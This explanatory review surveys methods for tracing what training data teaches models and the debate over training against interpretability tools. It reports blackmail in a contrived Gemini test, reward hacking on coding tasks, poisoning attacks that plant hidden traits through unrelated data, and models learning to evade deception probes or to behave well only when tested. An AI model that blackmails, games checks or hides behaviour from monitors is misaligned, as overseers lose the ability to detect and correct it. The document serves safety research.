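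Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The researchers run the old and new checkpoints side by side and choose each token using

amplified logit = new logit + α (new logit − old logit)

Suppose a model can only begin its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the logit for "Sure" is 12 below the logit for "Sorry" before training and 11.7 below it after a few steps. The trained model would say "Sure" about once in 120,000 attempts, so a tester would almost certainly miss the change. With α = 20, the gap shrinks to 11.7 − 20 × 0.3 = 5.7, and "Sure" appears about once in 300 attempts.

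Goodfire tested this on the small OLMo 2 1B by asking it to say something harmful about a birthday party in no more than 50 words. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied about once in 100. When 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The developer could have predicted the problem at that point and stopped the run.

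That test used a single prompt, and the model's answers were mostly unkind remarks rather than dangerous instructions. Goodfire also trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about her husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified model gave one about once in 30.

The method needs no training data, so it would work on a model whose developer had published only the two checkpoints. Because it doesn't use the data, it can't identify the examples responsible. It also exaggerates how common a behavior is, so Goodfire recommends it for finding problems, not for measuring them. Someone also has to choose prompts that might bring the behavior out.

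Comparing two checkpoints can also reveal what the training between them was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to identify the subject. Preference training on Dolci covers a wide range of subjects, so they would probably be harder to identify this way.

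### Reading and searching the data directly

The simplest way to trace a response is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for Olmo models across trillions of tokens and highlights the parts of a response that appear word for word in the data. For instance, one step in a model's correct solution to a competition problem was to calculate that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The search found that step in the post-training data.

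This can help check where a fact or phrase might have come from. But a match doesn't show that the model learned the phrase from that document, and many behaviors have no fixed wording. A search could find earlier copies of an invented web address, but it wouldn't show why a model invents addresses more often after training.

To find behaviors that have no fixed wording, a developer can describe the behavior to a language model and have it judge every example. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, that this can work well when the behavior is obvious from the documents. It works less well when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. In the August 2026 study of sycophancy, for example, a language model read all of Dolci's pairs and found no sign that training on them would make Olmo give in to users more often.

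### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the most extreme cases, the data have nothing to do with the trait. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about a study in *Nature*, describes a model that seems to pass on a preference for owls through hidden signals. In a typical experiment on this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too.

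A simplified calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters have changed by a small amount δ, which makes it like owls. This also changes its output on every other prompt, by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by

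η JᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject moves its parameters toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the student may pick up the teacher's other traits too. The argument requires both models to start from the same parameters, which fits the experimental finding that the effect appears mainly when teacher and student belong to the same model family.

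Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspects that the study's data still contained meaningful references to the trait, according to Scientific American. Alex Cloud, one of the study's researchers, replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't identify which ones were associated with a trait. Anthropic reports in a post about the work that other attempts to find the traits in the data also failed, both by language models and by people who read many of the examples.

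A second concern is that the effect is fragile. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that training on any data can change a model's answer to a question such as "What is your favorite tree?" Researchers who try many traits and report only the ones that seemed to transfer could mistake this change for subliminal learning.

Gradients may reveal signals in training data that readers can't see. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on truly random numbers, with no teacher involved. They calculated how much training on each number would push a model toward naming a particular favorite animal. They then retrained the original model on the same lists but skipped some numbers that pushed it away from that animal, and the model's favorite animal changed. The numbers that worked best varied between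 models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed.

This preliminary work used an artificial task, but it tested gradient-based scores by retraining, which the Georgia Tech study did not. It also shows that what an example teaches can depend on the particular model, and nobody could have found these signals by studying the numbers alone.

Olmo and Llama don't share their starting parameters with the Qwen models that wrote many of Dolci's responses, so subliminal learning in this strict sense probably explains little of what Dolci teaches. But other hidden traits can pass between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that works across different models, including GPT-4.1. Having another model paraphrase every example didn't stop the attack. Filtering the dataset also failed, even when the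 defender knew exactly how the attacker had planted the trait.

Rosser and colleagues used the poisoned datasets, along with clean versions, to test whether anyone could identify the planted trait. They report that their gradient-based method, GradDiff, can identify the trait without a description of what to look for. This is encouraging because language model judges struggle to do this. But a developer investigating a real dataset would rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

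### Why deleting examples can fail

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that deleting the SFT responses that show an unwanted trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it.

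The follow-up examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. When asked to summarize documents dated 2026, the model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. It sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It also expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find the source, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model in the same family. Both largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses, which came from two Chinese models. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused the difference. Distress fell whichever model wrote the responses, so its cause probably lies elsewhere.

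The researchers then looked for a smaller set of responses that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. They tried different treatments of these prompts:

| The 734 prompts | All other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Yes |

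Replacing the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. A developer who tried only deletion would have concluded that these examples didn't matter.

One explanation is that deleting responses on a subject leaves the model to behave in whatever way fits the rest of its training. If the other responses all come from Gemini, the model may behave as Gemini would, even on subjects no longer in its training data. Replacing the responses would instead give the model a different behavior to learn. The researchers don't know whether the remaining examples contain mild forms of the trait or whether the model infers a whole character from them. They think subliminal learning is unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters.

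These results are informal, and those for blackmail were noisy. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to raise the blackmail rate again.

Google DeepMind concludes from this that methods that score single examples can miss the cause of a behavior. These methods usually estimate the effect of removing a little data. If any sufficiently large part of the dataset would teach the behavior, removing a few examples changes nothing, so every example can score near zero even though together they cause the behavior.

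The pond fan fiction could be a case of this kind, since deleting the pairs that rewarded it made no real difference. Bhalla and colleagues could test this by keeping the prompts and writing new chosen responses. For the invented links, they could keep the requests for support services and replace each chosen response with an equally detailed one that names organizations without linking to them. In preference training, Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful responses more by swapping labels than by deleting the same pairs, which is some evidence that rewriting responses might work better than deleting pairs.

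### How often do teachers pass on their traits?

Several other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond Gemini. Conmy, who also worked on the study of Olmo's values, reproduced it with public models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. According to Rosser and colleagues, he showed that distress, blackmail and political censorship can pass from a teacher model to its student, and that filtering out the obvious examples doesn't reliably prevent this.

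koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, began with a Qwen model trained to favor gambles, which sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Students trained on its responses learned to do the same. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which gambling was allowed, so no answer in the data broke a rule. A filter for rule-breaking would have found nothing to remove.

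Teachers don't always pass on their traits, however. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American model on responses about finance from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that is much more likely to censor its answers on subjects sensitive in China than on comparable ones. The American model was no more censored than before. The researchers had an interest in this result because they work for CTGT, which offers models trained this way. The result could still be right, since responses about finance may reveal little about how a model handles politics. Whether a trait transfers probably depends on the prompts as well as the teacher.

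The effect of training examples can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks. Every prompt included an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When they added that instruction to other prompts, the model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, much like a model without this training. They then mixed in honest examples without the instruction until only 20% of the data involved cheating, and the rate rose to 16%.

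According to the researchers, the coding task and the instruction always appear together in the first dataset, so the model can learn to associate the cheating with the task. The honest examples include the task without the instruction or the cheating, so the model learns to associate the cheating with the instruction instead and misbehaves when the instruction appears elsewhere. The experiments used small models and specially built datasets, but they show that a developer can't always judge a group of examples without considering the others.

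### What this means for Goodfire's method

The methods differ in what they need, what they return and how far retraining supports them:

| Method | Needs | Returns | Evidence from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's feature clusters | Preference pairs, SFT checkpoint, autoencoder | Concepts the labels favor, with the pairs | Predicted many changes; deleting pairs restored refusals but did little for narrow behaviors |
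| Xiao and Aranguri's probe | Preference pairs, both checkpoints, examples of the behavior | A score for every pair | Deleting top pairs cut harmful responses by 63% |
| Sun and colleagues' value directions | Training data, starting checkpoint, a list of values | A predicted order of changes | Predictions were better than chance for most models |
| Gradient-based influence | Training data, a checkpoint, test questions | A score for every document or group | Long and Paulo changed a preference this way; Matlin and colleagues used unlearning instead |
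| Model diff amplification | Two checkpoints and some prompts | Examples of new behavior | Gave early warning in a real run; doesn't identify data |
| A language model as judge | Training data, a description of the behavior | A label or score for every example | Deleting pairs it judged toxic worked, but less well than the probe for large deletions |
| Replacing responses | Prompts, a second teacher, many training runs | Prompts whose responses carry a trait | Every result comes from retraining |

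Goodfire's method works best when chosen and rejected responses differ in a concept that the model already represents, as they do with refusal. A lesson spread thinly over the dataset is harder to find because Goodfire ranks its findings by size. Suppose a feature is present only in the chosen response in 26% of Dolci's pairs and only in the rejected response in 25%. The average score is then 0.01. With 260,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.0014, so the score is about seven standard errors from zero, but it would still come far down the list.

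Traits that come from the teacher's general style are a more serious problem. Goodfire's features may well detect part of the difference between the two Qwen models behind Dolci's delta-learning pairs, such as a warmer tone. But no one could tell from the warmer tone of the chosen responses that the trained model would abandon correct answers more often when users objected. The two behaviors are linked in the teacher, and perhaps in the student, but not in the text of the pairs.

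A developer has to test the models directly to find such a trait. They could measure it in the teachers before collecting responses, as the sycophancy study recommends. They could also run the first few percent of preference training and amplify the resulting change, using prompts from many subjects instead of only the prompts that the data analysis flagged. Goodfire developed both the amplification method and the feature clusters, so it could test on Dolci whether the increase in sycophancy shows up early.

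## Does using interpretability tools in training make them less reliable?

Goodfire used the refusal direction to filter preference pairs, reshape the loss and steer the model. A developer could use the same direction to inspect the finished model, but many AI safety researchers doubt that one tool can do both jobs. If training penalizes whatever a tool detects, the model may drop the unwanted behavior or keep it in a form that the tool misses.

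Suppose a model deceives users in 100 out of 1,000 conversations, and a probe detects 80 of these cases. Training against the probe might eliminate those 80 cases and leave 20. It might instead turn all 80 into forms of deception that the probe can't detect, which leaves 100. The probe detects nothing in either case, so the developer can't use it to tell whether deception fell by 80% or not at all.

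*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it, because training on that process would make it a less reliable way to notice when the model misbehaves.

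### Goodfire's case for "intentional design"

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, defends using interpretability during training. He wants developers to see what each training example would teach a model and choose which of those lessons it learns. In his example, ordinary training on texts that solve mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate improves a model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. A developer using intentional design would keep only the improvement in mathematics.

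McGrath accepts part of the objection. He says that removing the pirate direction from each training update eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model finds another way to represent it. He also agrees that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply train it to lower the probe's score. Goodfire's answer is to avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust a model's parameters) by changing what the data reward instead of trying to block the model from learning it.

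In the essay, McGrath calls the loss of an independent check "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. For a single test before release, developers could use slower tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. But McGrath warns that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so one change in the model could stop several of them from working. He describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical for now.

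### The debate on LessWrong

The day after the essay appeared, Benson (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One commenter replied that choosing among the lessons in a training update is safe only if developers understand all of them, because the training pressure will shift to the ones they don't.

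Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and has helped develop such methods, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow outputs as a stand-in but forbid activations. Training also tends to take the easiest route, so the tool doesn't have to be perfect if behaving well is easier to learn than evading it.

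Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain a probe every hundred steps or so. If training defeats a fixed probe, a developer can probably build a new one that works. But repeatedly retraining the probe and training the model against each new version could produce a model whose activations no simple probe can read. He also questions how much developers would lose, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models.

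Nanda's critics replied that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. One critic also expected AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it made models hide things, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and a change that defeats a simple probe might not defeat an activation oracle. He agreed that nobody yet knows, which is his main reason for wanting the research.

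Byrnes takes a position between the two. He thinks using interpretability to train language models is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect every unwanted thought. He makes an exception for a kind of AI, modeled on the brain, that stores beliefs and desires separately. A tool could read the beliefs to set rewards that directly change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. In a later footnote, he adds that such a system could still stumble on an undetected form of deception and be rewarded for repeating it.

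Some critics also feared that Goodfire would sell these methods to the leading AI companies. McGrath replied on the forum that those companies were unlikely to be major customers. He said he would endorse the methods for training the most advanced models only if someone found a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate.

### Reading, filtering and training on a score

The objection applies more to some parts of Goodfire's work than to others. Predicting what a model will learn from a dataset carries the least risk, because the measurements don't affect training until the researchers act on them.

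Filtering uses a score to choose which examples the model trains on. This puts no pressure on the model to change its activations, but any bad examples the score misses stay in the data. For example, the refusal score tends to miss responses that comply after a stern warning, so a filtered dataset may still teach the model to respond this way. Scoring the filtered dataset again would not reveal the problem, because the score would miss the same responses.

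Putting a score into the training objective carries the most risk, but the amount of risk depends on whether the model can change the score. In Bhalla and colleagues' safety study, the model could not change the scores because the researchers had stored them all before training began.

The reward-shaping loss, −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)), shows why this matters. Its gradient is

−σ(−βΔ − λ(s⁺ − s⁻)) · [β∇Δ + λ∇(s⁺ − s⁻)]

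where ∇ means the change with respect to the model's parameters, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the two responses. With stored scores, the last term is zero, so training can lower the loss only by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the researchers had recalculated the scores from the model as it trained, and let gradients pass through them, the last term would have rewarded changes in the activations too.

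For example, a pair might have a chosen response that refuses, a rejected response that complies, a score difference of 2 and a weight λ of −2. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the loss is −log σ(−4), or about 4.02. Training is supposed to reduce the loss by teaching the model to prefer the refusal, and the loss falls to 0.69 when βΔ reaches 4. If the scores were recalculated during training, the same loss could be reached by changing the activations until both responses had the same refusal score. The model would then be no more likely to refuse, and the refusal direction would no longer distinguish refusing from complying.

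The model also can't lower a stored score by writing differently, because the scored responses come from the dataset. But if a score computed with the SFT checkpoint is wrong, it stays wrong throughout training. The refusal direction may also stop working on the trained model, because any training can change how a model represents concepts.

### When the model writes the responses

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model writes new responses throughout training and can learn which ones earn a high score. An earlier Goodfire study, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used probes to reward Google's Gemma 3 12B for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new responses. The model being trained therefore could not raise its reward by changing its own activations,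 but it could still learn to write text that the probes misjudged. To make this harder, the researchers multiplied the reward by scores for readability and staying on topic.

After training, the model made 10% fewer false claims even without the correction system. With the system running and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections, the reduction was 58%. The model made about as many factual claims per response as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the claims using web search, which is a useful check from outside the model. However, Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

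The reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. When the researchers used them to choose the best correction, the success rate was about the same as with activations from the frozen copy, although they checked this in only one training run. McGrath's essay cites the study as evidence that a probe can still detect false claims after training. The comparison of reward probes is better evidence, because the probes that detected false claims were not the ones that gave rewards, and training never directly optimized against them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behavior was easier than evading the probe in this case, but say further training might change this.

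Other researchers have found cases where probes fail. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not detect. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so training had changed the activations as well as the wording. But their reward left the models no honest way to succeed, whereas Gemma could earn a high reward by admitting or fixing a mistake.

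In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that made it easy to cheat by writing the expected answer directly into the program. General deception probes became much worse at detecting this cheating, even when they were not used in the reward. Their AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained to recognize this kind of cheating still detected it perfectly. Probes can therefore become unreliable even when they are kept out of training, so developers need to test them again on the finished model.

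### Does the refusal direction still work after training?

Bhalla and colleagues ran one direct test of this on the models from their safety study. In each model family, they compared the SFT checkpoint, the ordinary DPO model and the strongest model from each type of fix. They used 1,000 prompts labeled harmful or benign, 800 to calculate refusal directions and 200 for testing.

The researchers steered each model with different multiples of the refusal direction as it answered the test prompts. WildGuard, a classifier, then labeled each answer for refusal and harmfulness. If the direction still affects refusals, the refusal rate should rise along an S-shaped curve as the multiple increases. A flat curve would mean the direction no longer has much influence.

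They did this twice for each model, once with the direction from the SFT checkpoint and once with a direction recalculated from the trained model. Both are necessary because training can move the refusal direction. For example, if activations had only two dimensions and training moved the refusal direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), adding the original direction would do nothing, but adding the recalculated one would still work, so the developer would only have to update the tool. If neither direction works, steering along a single direction no longer controls refusals.

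The refusal direction still worked after filtering and reward shaping, and the original and recalculated versions mostly had similar effects. The exception was training that steered away from refusal on the chosen responses, which left both versions with less influence on refusals, particularly when the researchers used them to push the model toward complying. The recalculated version lost less influence, which suggests that the direction had partly moved and that refusal had also become somewhat harder to control by steering.

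The researchers think this happened because they were using steering to strengthen refusals, while many of the pairs rewarded compliance. Training could reduce this conflict by making the model respond less to the added direction. Steering toward refusal on the rejected responses creates less pressure for that change, and it left the direction largely intact. Reward shaping doesn't force a change at any particular layer, which may be why it did little damage.

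This fits Goodfire's advice about not fighting backpropagation, but it also supports a limited version of the objection. Filtering and reward shaping used stored scores and never acted directly on the activations, so they were unlikely to damage the direction. Steering was the only method that altered the activations during training, and one of its two versions made the tool less effective.

The damage may have a safety benefit. If a model is harder to steer toward compliance, someone who has downloaded its weights may find it harder to remove its refusals and misuse it. But steering would also be less useful to developers who rely on it to study or control those refusals.

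The test measures whether the direction can control refusals, but not whether it can detect them. A direction can do one without the other, as happened with the planted habit of avoiding positions. Bhalla and colleagues could measure detection by scoring new responses from each trained model with the original direction and comparing the scores with WildGuard's judgments.

Refusal is also an easy case because it is visible in a model's answer. The safety benchmarks scored the models' text, so the drop in harmful responses would be real even if the refusal direction had stopped working. Critics worry most about behavior that doesn't show in the text, such as a model behaving well only because it has recognized a test. Developers may be able to detect that only from the model's internals.

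The largest model in the test had 70 billion parameters, and each model received only brief preference training. A more capable model might have more ways to represent the same behavior, and longer training would give it more chances to find one that the tool misses. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes against a deception probe for increasing lengths of time, then checking each one with tools that weren't used in training.
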